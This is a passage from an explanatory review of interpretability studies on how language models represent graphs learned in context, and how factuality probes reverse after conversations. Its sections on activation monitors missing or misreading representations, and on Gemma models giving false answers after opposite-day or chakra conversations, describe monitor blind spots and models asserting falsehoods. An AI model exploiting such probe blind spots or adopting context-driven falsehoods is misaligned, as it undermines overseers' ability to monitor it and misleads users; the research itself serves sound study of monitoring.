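This check can't detect whether the model copies pairs. The test walks were new in the sense that the context contained neither the whole walk nor any four consecutive words from it, but the context could still contain every pair. A 6 by 6 grid has 60 links and therefore 120 possible steps, so a walk of 1,024 words takes each step eight or nine times on average. Seeing a pair once more would hardly change the predictions of a model that copies pairs.

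Straightening doesn't separate the two explanations any better. If four different words follow one another and their vectors are equally long and perpendicular, the path turns by 120 degrees at each word. If each activation also contains half the vector of the next word, the turn shrinks to about 100 degrees. A model that gets better at adding the next word's vector to its activations would therefore straighten the path, even if it represented nothing else about the grid.

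Across five context lengths, average straightening and the neighbors' logits correlated at 0.99. But both rise with context length, so the five averages would correlate strongly even if neither affected the other. Hosseini and colleagues did not change the path's straightness to test whether predictions depend on it.

In few-shot tasks, where the prompt gives several solved examples before a new question, the effect on straightness varied by task and by part of the prompt. When the task was naming a country's capital, the path through the question became less straight after the first example. The path through the fixed formatting between question and answer became steadily straighter with more examples, while the straightness of the path through the answer didn't change. In a set of riddles, the path through the answer became less straight with more examples.

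Hosseini and colleagues infer that models have several strategies, only some of which straighten the path. The pattern also fits a simpler description, that straightening appears where repetition makes the text predictable. Formatting repeats exactly, so copying predicts it well, whereas copying the previous country's capital gives a wrong answer. Straightening on the grid is therefore weak evidence that the model has inferred a graph.

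### Hidden nodes and withheld pairs

Hosseini and colleagues also designed a harder task with a hidden 4 by 4 grid. Each node stands for a category, such as animals, food or emotions, and has four words related in meaning. Each time the walk visits a node, one of its four words is picked at random and added to the text. The model therefore has to handle 64 words, and a link between two nodes can appear as any of 16 word pairs.

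The walks were up to 2,048 words long. The 24 links between nodes and two possible orders for each pair give 768 valid steps from word to word. Each step occurs fewer than three times on average, so a copier has far fewer repetitions to copy than on the ordinary grid. The model still learned to score the words of neighboring nodes above other words, and the difference between short and long contexts was large (d = 2.7).

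To check that the model had not just memorized pairs, the researchers removed some word pairs from the context while keeping others that joined the same two nodes. Suppose one node has the words "rain", "snow", "wind" and "cloud", and a neighboring node has "dog", "cat", "horse" and "sheep". The context might contain "snow dog" and "rain cat" but never "rain dog". The test walk then includes "rain dog". A model could predict this step if it had grouped the words into nodes and learned that the two nodes are linked.

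The model scored well above its short-context level on withheld pairs (d = 2.2), but below its level on ordinary pairs in a long context (d = 0.78). The path through the withheld steps was also straighter than in a short context (d = 0.6). These results are much better evidence than the 6 by 6 grid, because a model that only copies exact pairs can't predict a pair that never occurred.

The model predicts words better for ordinary pairs than for withheld ones. If it relied only on the inferred links between nodes, it would do equally well on both, so its memory of particular pairs also seems to help.

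The measure of success could make the result look stronger than it is. Hosseini and colleagues count the model as successful when the combined logits for all valid neighbors are higher than those for non-neighbors. The valid neighbors of "rain" include "cat", "horse" and "sheep", which followed "rain" in the context. Unless the test counted only the withheld words, some of the score came from pairs the model had seen.

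### Could softer copying predict a withheld pair?

Even if the test counted only the withheld words, copying might explain the result if induction heads respond to partial matches. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) studied this in small transformers trained on random sequences where the probabilities for the next token depended on the last k tokens. When k is large, the same k tokens rarely recur, so a network that counts only exact matches has few matches to count. It also gives zero probability to any token that has not yet followed those k tokens.

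They proved that an induction circuit can compute a softer estimate. In a simplified form, the probability of token m is

P(m) = Σ e^(β·n(s)) over earlier positions s that hold m, divided by Σ e^(β·n(s)) over all earlier positions

Here n(s) is how many of the k tokens before position s match the corresponding tokens of the current context, and β sets how much each match increases the position's weight. With k = 2 and β = 2, a position has a weight of about 55 if both tokens match, 7 if one matches, and 1 if neither does. When β is very large, only full matches matter. When β is moderate and the full context has never occurred, partial matches determine the prediction. Networks, including ordinary two-layer transformers, learned to spread their attention this way.

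This kind of matching can favor a withheld pair without any information about meaning or the map. Suppose the text ends in "cat rain" and has never contained "rain dog", but contains "cat snow dog" earlier. A head that matches only "cat" would give some weight to "dog", the word two places after the earlier "cat". On the 4 by 4 grid, a word two places after an earlier "cat" belongs to a neighbor of the current node about 70% of the time on average, compared with about 21% for a word picked at random from the text.

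A second possibility is that heads match words with similar meanings. D'Angelo and colleagues did not study this, because in their networks two tokens either match or don't. But the words at each hidden node are related, so a head at "rain" might also attend to the words that followed "snow", "wind" and "cloud".

To calculate what such a head would predict, suppose for simplicity that every node has four neighbors and each of the 64 words occurs 32 times. Each valid step then occurs twice. Suppose also that the head gives a weight of 50 to a position after "rain", 5 to a position after one of the three related words, and 1 to any other.

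| Candidate for the word after "rain" | Times after "rain" | Times after a related word | Times after other words | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat", a seen neighbor | 2 | 6 | 24 | 154 |
| "dog", a withheld neighbor | 0 | 6 | 24 | 54 |
| A word from a node that isn't a neighbor | 0 | 0 | 32 | 32 |

The weights are made up, but their order is the one Hosseini and colleagues observed. The withheld neighbor ranks above non-neighbors and below the seen neighbor.

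Some evidence suggests that real heads copy by meaning. In a replication note published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis reports that the copying part of an induction head in two-layer models includes "some fuzzy matching of semantically similar tokens". In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads in larger models that copy the meaning of a whole word, which they call concept induction heads. Token induction heads, by contrast, copy exact tokens. In Llama-2-7B, removing the concept heads made the model worse at listing translations, synonyms and antonyms of words in the prompt, but not at copying the words exactly. When the token heads were removed instead, the model could no longer copy nonsense text, and it paraphrased ordinary sentences when asked to repeat them.

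The results in Llama-3-8B were similar. These findings affect how to interpret the ablations in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, which ranked heads by how they respond to repeated random tokens. That method finds token heads, and Feucht and colleagues report little overlap between the top token heads and the top concept heads. Concept heads could therefore account for some of the accuracy that remained after the ablation.

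The withheld-pair test leaves open the possibility that soft matching produces the result in Gemma-2-27B, because the words at each node are already similar from training. The evidence above doesn't establish that it does. Copying a synonym is different from predicting "dog" because "dog" once followed "snow", and nobody has removed the soft-matching heads during the test.

Giving each hidden node four unrelated words would be more informative, because similarities learned in training would no longer help. To predict withheld pairs, the model would have to treat, say, "rain" and "math" as alike because they occur among the same neighbors. An induction head that matched words this way would still be copying, but it would rely on an in-context representation. The experimenters would also have to place each withheld pair after a break in the walk, so that the model couldn't find the answer by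 matching the preceding word.

Another test uses hidden states that a single word doesn't reveal. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes at random and produces the tokens. In most of these models, two situations can have the same next-token probabilities but differ in what comes later, so a language model could predict the next token without representing the difference.

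### A text about two graphs

In their experiment with mixed walks on a 16-word grid and a 16-word ring, Kowalyshyn and colleagues also examined how much context Llama-3.1-8B needs to learn each graph. They argue that a model that infers structure should need more evidence for a more complex graph, whereas copying should treat all graphs alike. They measured complexity by the number of bits it takes to list the links, which is 96 for the grid and 64 for the ring. They then fitted S-shaped curves to the model's accuracy, with an initial bias of

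b = b₀ − λ × complexity

A lower b means the model needs more context before its accuracy rises. The fit gave a positive λ, which the researchers interpret as a preference for the simpler graph.

With only two graphs, however, a positive λ is equivalent to the grid having the lower b, and anything else that makes the ring easier would also produce one. The ring has 32 possible steps and the grid 48, so in a text of a given length each step on the ring occurs 1.5 times as often. A copier whose confidence grows with repetition would therefore also learn the ring faster. Kowalyshyn and colleagues also point out that the grid's curve rises later when more of the text comes from the ring, but such a text contains fewer grid steps to copy.

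Kowalyshyn and colleagues also cite the PCA plots, where the two graphs appeared in different components. They argue that copying would produce a single blend of the two graphs, not two separable structures. However, a blend can contain both structures if the same words have unrelated positions on the two graphs. Neighbor mixing adds to each word some of its grid neighbors and some of its ring neighbors. If the text contains equal amounts of both walks, one round of mixing enlarges the slowest patterns on both graphs by a factor of roughly 1.4 and barely changes an average pattern, so PCA could show both graphs.

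The energy measurements don't support Kowalyshyn and colleagues' interpretation either. The researchers report that the model's internal geometry and its behavior change together as it learns the ring, but the normalized Dirichlet energy, which should fall as the map improves, rose slightly. The increase is smaller than the reported uncertainty, so the fairest conclusion is that the measure shows no improvement.

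### Transferring a graph between texts

Kowalyshyn and colleagues also tested whether activations that carry information about the graph control the predictions. They used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. They prepared 200 pairs of 1,400-word texts. Each pair had one text from the grid and one from the ring, both ending in the same word. They ran the model on one text (the "corrupt" run) and replaced its activation at the last word with the one from the other text (the "clean" run).

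They scored the result as the average logit of the last word's neighbors on the clean graph minus the average logit of its neighbors on the corrupt graph. They scaled this contrast so that 0 means no change from the corrupt run and 1 means the prediction fully matches the clean run. They also computed an unscaled contrast for held-out links, which are clean-graph links that the corrupt text had never crossed at the last word.

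| Patch after layer | Scaled effect | Contrast for held-out links |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.598 | −2.814 |
| 26 | 0.860 | 0.492 |
| 30 | 0.987 | 2.000 |

The effect of nearly 1 after layer 30 is unsurprising, because only two layers remain and patching the final activation would give exactly 1 however the model arrived at its prediction.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues consider the held-out links a test of whether the patch only replays steps that the model has observed, but the links are missing only from the text that receives the activation. The activation comes from a text whose walk almost certainly crossed them. On the grid, for example, a 1,400-word walk crosses each of the 24 links about 58 times on average. Induction heads in the clean run could have copied the neighbors from that text, and the patch would then transfer the copied prediction. A fair test would have to leave the links out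 of both texts.

Copying also explains why the held-out contrast is negative after layer 16. Induction heads in the later layers still read from the corrupt text, so they push the prediction back toward that text's graph. A later patch leaves fewer heads to do this. Kowalyshyn and colleagues likewise take the delay as a sign that local transitions remain important.

To steer the model, they averaged the last word's activation over 1,000 grid texts and subtracted the average over 1,000 ring texts. They then added α times this difference to activations in new ring texts. Setting α = 5 recovered 0.449 of the contrast between the ring and grid runs, while α = −5 moved the contrast by 0.192 in the opposite direction. Random vectors of the same length and vectors from shuffled labels had almost no effect.

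These controls show that the direction is specific, but the effect is modest for the size of the intervention. Adding the full average difference between the two kinds of text (α = 1) produced an effect of only 0.087.

It is also unclear whether steering makes the model predict the grid or only weakens its prediction of the ring. The contrast is a difference between the logits of grid neighbors and ring neighbors, so it moves toward the grid if the ring logits fall, even if the grid logits don't rise. If the model favors the correct graph equally strongly in both kinds of text, erasing its preference for the ring would score 0.5, slightly more than the best result. The steering vector could plausibly do something like this. A word has two neighbors on the ring and an average of three on the grid, so part of the difference between the texts may be that the next word is less certain on the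 grid. Reporting the two sets of logits separately would resolve this. Kowalyshyn and colleagues report that the logits for held-out links were hard to move with a single vector, which is evidence against the vector switching the model to a complete grid.

They conclude that induction circuits and representations of the graph's structure operate in parallel, and that asking whether the model believes in a structure or copies may be a false choice. This account is plausible, and it would explain why Gemma-2-27B predicted withheld pairs better than chance but worse than seen ones. However, a copier with soft matching would produce the same ranking, and none of the grid-and-ring results requires the model to infer a link that was absent from the text it was predicting from.

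## Can the model use the map for another task?

A model can continue a walk by copying pairs, so its accuracy at continuing the walk is weak evidence that it uses the map. A better test is a question the model can't answer by copying a pair. Lepori and colleagues put such questions after the walk. They also checked whether models could still predict the next word when the walk and the prediction were in different parts of the prompt.

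They call a representation deployable in a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response to that context. It is inert if researchers can decode it but the model doesn't use it there. A flexibly deployable representation also works in contexts other than the one that produced it. The same map could be deployable for continuing a walk but inert for answering which word lies two rows below "box". Interventions during graph tracing, such as those of Kowalyshyn and colleagues, test only whether the model uses the map to continue the walk. If the map is a by-product of attention to the preceding word, it might be inert for both tasks.

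### Testing where the map is clearest

Lepori and colleagues used the four open models in which they had reproduced the map: Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 13B. The graphs were again square grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. For the lines, the prompts contained randomly drawn pairs of neighboring words instead of a walk.

The researchers used distance correlation to choose how much text to give each model. This is the correlation between the distances separating pairs of class means and the numbers of steps separating the same pairs on the graph. In the earlier example of apple, bird and car on a line, the vectors start at (0, 0), (3, 4) and (1, 0). The distances from apple to bird, bird to car and apple to car are 5, 4.5 and 1, while the steps are 1, 1 and 2. The correlation is −0.99 because the two words at the ends of the line have the closest vectors. If bird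 moves to (1, 0) and car to (2, 0), the distances become 1, 1 and 2, and the correlation is 1.

For each model and graph, they picked the context length with the highest distance correlation, averaged over the last and third-to-last layers. The lengths ranged from 100 to 1,600 words or pairs. The failures that followed are therefore unlikely to be due to a missing map.

### The same walk in a reply and in a message

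Chat models separate the user's messages from their own replies with formatting tokens. In one condition, the walk formed the beginning of the model's own reply, and the model only had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, with an instruction to predict the next word, so the model had to answer at the start of its reply, several formatting tokens after the last word of the walk. Lepori and colleagues ran both conditions with 1,000 random placements of the words.

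The models reliably gave a valid next word when they continued their own reply, but struggled when the walk was in the user's message. The map was about equally good in both conditions, and the small differences favored the user's message. The models still struggled even when they all received 1,500 words or pairs.

Induction circuits would produce the same drop. They recall what followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but when the walk is in the user's message, the current token is a formatting token that never came before any word of the walk. The model has to find the last word and then look up its neighbors. The result is therefore equally consistent with the model being unable to reach the map from the later position and with the model never having used the map.

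The map may also be hard to use because it is clearest in the deep layers, though it exists in earlier ones too. An attention head can read only what earlier layers have written at other positions. The output of the third-to-last layer therefore reaches heads in just two more layers, and no head reads the output of the last layer, so a later token has little opportunity to compute anything from the map at that depth. Lepori and colleagues speculate that special training, or interventions that supply the information to earlier layers, could partly fix this.

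### Two steps down

Their second task, adaptive world modeling, requires the model to infer a relation that the walk doesn't give directly. The prompt contains the walk, followed by a few examples of a rule and a new word to which the model must apply it. The prompt doesn't name the rule, because a walk doesn't determine which side of the grid is up.

In the main experiment of Park and colleagues, the grid has "apple" in the top left corner, and moving two steps down leads from "apple" to "car" and from "house" to "plane". There are only eight such pairs, so the prompt gives six as examples. Besides these two, they might be "rock" to "code", "bird" to "egg", "milk" to "opera" and "math" to "phone". If the model then receives "box", the correct answer is "sun". These two words are never next to each other in the walk, so the model can't get the answer by copying a pair from it.

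A one-step rule is easier because the answer appears next to the query word in the walk. Lepori and colleagues calculated how often a model would be right if it picked a neighbor at random. On the line of 16 words, 15 have a word after them. The first has one neighbor and the other 14 have two, so the expected accuracy is (1 + 14 × ½)/15, or 53%. It is 52% on the longer line, 33% on the 4 by 4 grid and 31% on the 5 by 5 grid.

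The open models did poorly overall. On the 4 by 4 grid, one of the better cases, they reached about 40% accuracy on both the one-step and the two-step rule. Guessing among all 16 words would give about 6%, but a model can do better than that on the two-step rule by elimination. Each word belongs to exactly one of the eight pairs, so a model can rule out every word it has already seen in an example. The six examples use 12 words and the query uses one more, which leaves "sun", "sand" and "mango". Matsutani and colleagues, who studied the same task later, point out that guessing among these three gives 33%. The models' score of about 40% on the two-step rule is only slightly higher.

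The one-step result is even weaker considering that a model could rule out some answers by elimination. The examples show 10 of the 12 possible pairs, and no word is the answer to two different queries. A model that remembered every neighbor and guessed among those not yet used as answers would score about 59%. The open models scored well below this, so they were not making full use of the pairs in the walk, let alone a map.

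### Do the models fail at the rule or at the map?

A model could have a usable map and still fail because it can't work out the rule from examples. To check this, Lepori and colleagues replaced the walk with a list of each word's coordinates, such as row 0 and column 0 for "city". Some models then scored above 75% on the 4 by 4 grid with one-step and two-step rules. Results varied but were typically much higher than with the walk.

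This shows that learning the rule isn't the only obstacle. But written coordinates turn the problem into simple arithmetic, so the result doesn't show that the models could apply the rule to a map in their activations. A model given the list can detect that the row number goes up by two. To use the map, it has to extract the positions from its activations first, and the map's axes differ for every placement of the words.

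Lepori and colleagues also computed the Dirichlet energy of the words inside the examples, normalized as before, and divided it by the energy of the same words in the walk. The ratio was above 1, so the graph was less clear in the examples than in the walk. They take this as a sign that the model isn't applying what it learned from the walk.

Neighbor mixing could explain the difference more simply. In the examples, a word comes after formatting, or shortly after a word two steps away on the graph, so previous-token heads have no graph neighbor to add. The map would then be weaker in the examples even if the model could use it.

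### Reasoning models from 2025

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer can list the links and work through them in text, so they don't have to rely on activations alone. Lepori and colleagues tested four such models from 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. Each read 1,500 words or pairs. The Gemini models could write up to 5,000 tokens of reasoning, and the GPT-5 models set their own limit.

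Several of them did much better than the open models on the lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on the grids. Lines are easier to work out in text because at most two words are two steps away from any word, and the examples show which direction to take. On the 5 by 5 grid, eight words are two steps away from the center, and the model has to tell straight moves from diagonal ones.

The two Gemini models got nearly everything right when the prompt listed the coordinates, which shows they were able to learn the rule. The researchers couldn't examine these models' activations, so they asked the models to describe the structure behind a walk. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers and accepted any that mentioned a grid of the right size, even if the words were in the wrong places. Both models did fairly well by this lenient standard, but not perfectly. Telling them the size of the grid, and that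 the examples map one position to another, improved their accuracy on the rules, but not to 100%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash often did better with written reasoning switched off, most clearly when it had to predict the next word on a line. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose reasoning can't be switched off completely, mostly did worse when limited to 128 tokens. Lepori and colleagues speculate, without direct evidence, that Flash relies on its activations when it can't write out its reasoning, and that it may have learned to use the map in this narrow setting. If so, Flash can use the map, but faulty written reasoning overrides it.

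Most of the 2025 reasoning models also predicted the next word well on the placement task, but Flash did not. Therefore, not all language models have difficulty with a walk in the user's message.

### Solved demonstrations and newer models

Models may also fail because the prompt doesn't indicate that the examples relate to the walk. Lepori and colleagues tested this on the 5 by 5 grid by repeating the task three times in one prompt, each time with a 500-word walk and three examples of the rule. They then asked a final question, but accuracy was still poor.

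But three repetitions may not be enough to teach a model how the parts of the prompt fit together. Matsutani and colleagues gave models up to 32 solved demonstrations, each with its own walk, examples and answer. All used the same graph, but the words (names of fruits) were in different places on the graph each time, so a model couldn't copy an answer from one demonstration to the next. The walks were only 48 to 80 words long.

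The demonstrations raised accuracy on the two-step rule for open models from the Qwen3, Llama, Gemma and Ministral families. They also helped when they came from graphs of a different shape. Demonstrations that lacked the walk, or that gave random answers, helped much less. With demonstrations, the token from which the model predicts its answer attended relatively more to the walk and less to the examples. The Dirichlet energy of the words in the examples also fell, which means the map became clearer there. These changes suggest that the models failed earlier partly because they did not connect the two parts of the prompt.

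Much of the improvement in the smaller models comes from elimination. Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the words of the final walk, which destroys the links but keeps the list of words. The Qwen3 models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, still did almost as well as before. The models had apparently learned from the demonstrations to avoid words already used in the examples.

Newer closed models did use the links. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra scored above 80% with 32 demonstrations, even with its written reasoning turned off and its answers limited to 16 tokens. Shuffling the walk clearly reduced its accuracy and that of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus. The researchers left out every question whose answer appeared exactly two words before or after the query word in the walk. To find that "sun" is two steps below "box", a model therefore had to combine "box sand" and "sand sun" from separate places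 in the walk.

Lepori and colleagues write in their abstract that even the best models "cannot reliably leverage novel patterns presented in-context". That claim is out of date for this task. However, a model may be able to find the answer just by joining two remembered links, at least after elimination has left only three candidates. GPT-6.1-Terra's score is good evidence that it infers relations that are not stated in the text, but not that it uses a two-dimensional map to infer them.

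### Erasing the map

Low accuracy is only indirect evidence that the map is inert. The definition of inertness concerns what causes the model's answers, and a model could rely on the map and still answer wrongly for another reason. Lepori and colleagues did not change the activations to see whether the answers changed.

Matsutani and colleagues did this in the Qwen3 models. They fitted a probe that projects the words onto a plane (or four dimensions, for one of the graphs) where neighbors lie close together. They then deleted the differences between the words in that plane from the activations of the final walk, fitted a new probe to what was left, and repeated. As a control, they deleted equally large differences in random directions. The table shows how much each deletion lowered the log-probability of the correct answer for the smallest model on the 4 by 4 grid.

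| Demonstrations | Map erased | Random directions erased |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.117 | 0.221 |
| 16 | 0.106 | 0.052 |

Without demonstrations, erasing the map does less damage than erasing random directions, as expected if the model does not use the map. With 16 demonstrations, erasing the map does about twice as much damage as erasing random directions. The damage relative to random directions increased in all 15 combinations of three models and five graphs, and the increase was statistically significant in 12. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that demonstrations make the model use the map more, but still only partly.

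The absolute numbers make this conclusion less certain. In the table, the damage from erasing the map hardly changes, and the comparison shifts because random deletions become less harmful. Demonstrations increased the damage from erasing the map in only eight of the 15 combinations, but reduced the damage from random deletions in all 15. Random deletions may measure the model's general fragility, in which case subtracting their effect is right. But the evidence that the map itself becomes more important then depends on whether this control is valid.

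### What a monitor learns from an inert representation

A monitor that reads activations usually has a practical purpose, such as predicting whether the model is about to do something harmful. Suppose a user's message states that "milk" will stand for an explosive, and a probe detects the new meaning at the word "milk". This shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it for the request that follows. If it doesn't, the model may answer as though "milk" were still a drink, and the probe will have raised an alarm about a meaning that didn't affect the answer.

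A representation that is inert in one kind of prompt is also not necessarily harmless. In the Qwen3 models, task accuracy rose with demonstrations, but a newly fitted probe could decode the map about equally well with and without them. A monitor that checked only whether the map was present would have missed the improvement.

Matsutani and colleagues scored their probes by how often they ranked a pair of neighbors as closer together than a pair of non-neighbors, so guessing would score 0.5. In the last layer of the smallest Qwen3 model, a probe fitted to prompts without demonstrations scored 0.76 on prompts of the same kind. On prompts with 16 demonstrations, it scored 0.66, while a probe fitted to the new prompts scored 0.74. The map had mostly moved to other directions, but the old probe alone would have suggested that it had faded.

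Whether a model can use a representation may also depend on the token. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) studied vectors that carry a task from one prompt to another. When such a vector is inserted into a prompt without examples, the model performs the task. A probe could identify the task from the examples throughout the context, but transferable vectors appeared only at certain tokens. A probe's result is therefore a better guide to the model's next action if interventions at the same kind of token, in the same kind of prompt, have shown that the action depends on what the probe detects.

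## Conversations that reverse a factuality direction

Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind used conversations, which are closer to how people use chatbots than hundreds of moves on a hidden grid. After a conversation, their factuality direction still separated true answers from false ones on unrelated questions. On questions about the conversation's topic, however, false answers often scored as factual and true ones as non-factual.

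### The factuality margin

Their main model was Gemma 3 27B. To test it at a given point in a conversation, they appended a yes/no question as a user message and scored both "Yes" and "No" as the model's reply, regardless of which the model would have chosen. The scores came from a logistic regression trained on generic questions.

The right answer is "Yes" for half the questions in each set. Without this balance, a direction that only separated "Yes" from "No" could be mistaken for one that tracks factuality.

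The factuality margin summarizes the scores for a set of questions:

M = Σ [s(q, factual answer) − s(q, non-factual answer)]

The sum runs over the questions q, and s is the probe score w·h + b. The margin is positive when the factual answers score higher overall and negative when they score lower.

Suppose a set has two questions: whether the Moon is smaller than the Earth (yes) and whether people can breathe underwater unaided (no). With made-up scores, the margin works out as follows:

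| Context | Moon: factual, non-factual | Breathing: factual, non-factual | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5, −0.7 | 0.9, −0.4 | 2.2 + 1.3 = 3.5 |
| Every score lower by 2 | −0.5, −2.7 | −1.1, −2.4 | 2.2 + 1.3 = 3.5 |
| Moon answers swapped | −0.7, 1.5 | 0.9, −0.4 | −2.2 + 1.3 = −0.9 |

In the second row, the shift cancels out and the margin is unchanged. A general leaning toward "Yes" also cancels out, since it widens the gap for the Moon question and narrows the gap for the other by the same amount. Neither effect can make the margin negative. But because the margin is a total, it can be negative even when the answers to one question have kept their sides, as in the last row.

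### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues began with a short prompt in which false answers are expected. The user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of each real answer. In replies that the researchers wrote by hand, the model plays along by saying that it is not opposite day. In the next two exchanges, it says that the Fortune 500 companies are all based in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the Sun.

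Gemma 3 27B continued the game. Its accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% without context to 11.8% after the prompt, and its accuracy on questions about its own identity fell from 90.0% to 26.7%.

When a factuality direction was fitted only on questions without context, it also reversed, and false answers scored as factual after a few exchanges. An ethics direction fitted on moral questions flipped too. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) had earlier made a similar comparison in two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which judged statements as true or false under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions.

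The flip doesn't show that the model lost track of the truth. The direction may have measured something that coincides with truth in ordinary prompts, such as which answer the model is likely to give. For example, suppose an activation has only two entries. The first is 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one. The second is 1 for the answer the model is more likely to give and −1 for the other. A direction of w = (1, 2) then gives these scores:

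| Prompt | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (1, 1), score 3 | (−1, −1), score −3 |
| Opposite day | (1, −1), score −1 | (−1, 1), score 1 |

The problem doesn't show up on ordinary prompts because the two entries always agree there. If the training data also include opposite-day prompts, still labeled by real-world truth, then w = (1, 2) mislabels every answer in those prompts. The direction (1, 0) labels every answer correctly in both kinds of prompt.

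Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted the direction on both kinds of prompt for the rest of the study, so that it had to classify answers by their truth whether the model was answering honestly or playing the game. The old and new directions gave similar results in the conversations they tested next, so the reversals there are unlikely to reflect only which answer the model was about to give.

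### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

One conversation was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, about chakras (the energy centers of some Indian spiritual traditions), the model's replies reinforced misleading ideas. The researchers took conversations from earlier research or had another model write them, and changed the names so the model in the script was called Gemma.

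By the end of each conversation, the margin for questions on its topic had become negative, while the margin for generic questions stayed positive. The model's own answers changed in much the same way:

| Questions | No context | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
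| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The score of 0% is surprising because a model that had simply become agreeable and said "Yes" to everything would have scored 50%, since the right answer is "No" half the time. To score 0%, the model must also have said "No" to every true claim about chakras.

The chakra conversation also lowered accuracy on questions about the model's identity to 63.3%, so its effects extended beyond its topic. In the consciousness conversation, scores for all answers shifted somewhat toward the non-factual side, but the reversal was still clear when the researchers plotted factual and non-factual answers separately. It is also more debatable which answers about a model's consciousness are factual, so the chakra questions are a clearer example of the reversal.

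The reversal occurs at more than one layer. In Gemma 3 27B, a probe can reliably detect factuality from around layers 24 to 26 onward, and the results at the end of both conversations were fairly similar across those layers, especially in the one about chakras.

The old factuality direction still ranks answers to the generic questions correctly. It would have failed on them if factuality had moved to a new direction for every subject. The answers on one topic have moved to the other side of the old direction, but the direction as a whole has not reversed. On the word grid, by contrast, the whole set of words takes on a new arrangement, usually only after a much longer context.

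### Live conversations, arguments and stories

In these experiments, Gemma read a script that it had not written, so reading a conversation in which the replies are attributed to it is enough to cause the reversal. Lampinen and colleagues found a similar reversal when they let the model write its own side of a conversation.

In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, one for and one against. After a few turns, the factuality scores swing back and forth depending on which side the model is speaking for. Consecutive replies share most of their preceding text, so the accumulated content alone can't explain the swings.

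The researchers then tried stories, which the model supplies at the user's request. A story puts unusual claims into the context without the model asserting them in its own voice. The scores hardly changed after a story about a civilization living inside the Sun. They changed somewhat more after a story about a language model that becomes conscious and shares the tested model's name, but still much less than in the conversations. This comparison is suggestive at best, because there were only two stories and they differed from the conversations in more ways than being fictional.

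A change of role can also undo part of the reversal. At the end of the chakra conversation, the researchers told the model it had been under evaluation and asked it to report anything problematic in its replies. In the scripted reply, the model criticizes what it said earlier. The margin for chakra questions then moved much of the way back but stayed below zero.

The same exchange lowered the margin for generic questions, which the researchers had not expected. The model still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly. The researchers suggest that criticizing its own replies may have made the model less confident about its next answers, but they didn't test this.

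The effect was stronger in larger models. Gemma 3 12B showed clear but somewhat weaker reversals, and Gemma 3 4B showed little reliable change. It is hard to tell whether this is due to size itself or to the small model's poorer handling of long contexts. Either way, these results give no reason to expect the problem to disappear as models grow.

There is less evidence from outside the Gemma family. In Qwen3 14B, the factuality and ethics directions both flipped on opposite day, although the results were noisier. But the model answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly without context, which is about chance. That left no reliable baseline for measuring a reversal, so the researchers didn't test it on the two conversations.

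### Finding a direction without labels

A logistic regression learns from labeled answers, so one might suspect the labels. Lampinen and colleagues therefore also tried Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022 and that needs no labels. For each question, CCS looks at the activations for "Yes" and "No" and assigns each answer a probability of being true. It searches for a direction that makes the following quantity small, averaged over all questions:

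[p(Yes) − (1 − p(No))]² + [the smaller of p(Yes) and p(No)]²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one. The second rules out the easy solution of giving every answer a probability of 0.5. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0 + 0.01, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25.

The researchers ran the search 100 times on a middle layer of Gemma 3. They kept the 70 directions that labeled at least 90% of new generic questions correctly without any context. Most of these directions also scored better than chance on consciousness and chakra questions in an empty context. After the conversations, they often scored at or below chance on the same questions.

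CCS is a poor remedy, because many of its directions also failed on generic questions after a conversation, although the logistic regression had still worked on those questions. Its results also aren't entirely independent evidence that the model's representation of truth itself had reversed, because any property that one answer has and the other lacks would satisfy the CCS formula, including agreement with what the model has just been saying.

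### Steering that works backwards

The main experiments use activations from the answer token, when the answer is already in the text, so those activations can't have caused it. To test an intervention, Lampinen and colleagues had to use activations from the token just before the answer. There they fitted a different direction that predicts whether the answer is "Yes", again using generic questions with and without the opposite-day prompt.

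In an empty context, adding this direction made the model more likely to answer "Yes" to questions about both consciousness and chakras. After the chakra conversation, adding it pushed the model toward "No" on chakra questions, but after the consciousness conversation it still made "Yes" more likely. A direction can therefore keep its effect through one long conversation and lose or reverse it in another.

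The effect may reverse because the direction marks the claim in the question as true, which ordinarily leads to the answer "Yes". After the chakra conversation, the model answers "No" to true claims about chakras, so strengthening the mark could lead to "No". The direction would keep its meaning, but later layers would respond to it differently. The consciousness conversation left 36.4% of the answers correct, which could be why the usual effect survived there. The published results don't test this explanation.

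Steering can also weaken over a conversation, rather than reverse as it did in the chakra result. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) steered Qwen3-8B toward five concepts over 20-turn conversations and measured the share of replies that expressed the concept in fluent language. With a common method that adds a fixed vector to the activations, the share fell from 36% to 10% because the model got stuck repeating itself. With a stronger method, it fell from 52% to 37%. Even with a written instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, it fell from 91% to 71%.

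### A role, a belief or the wrong label?

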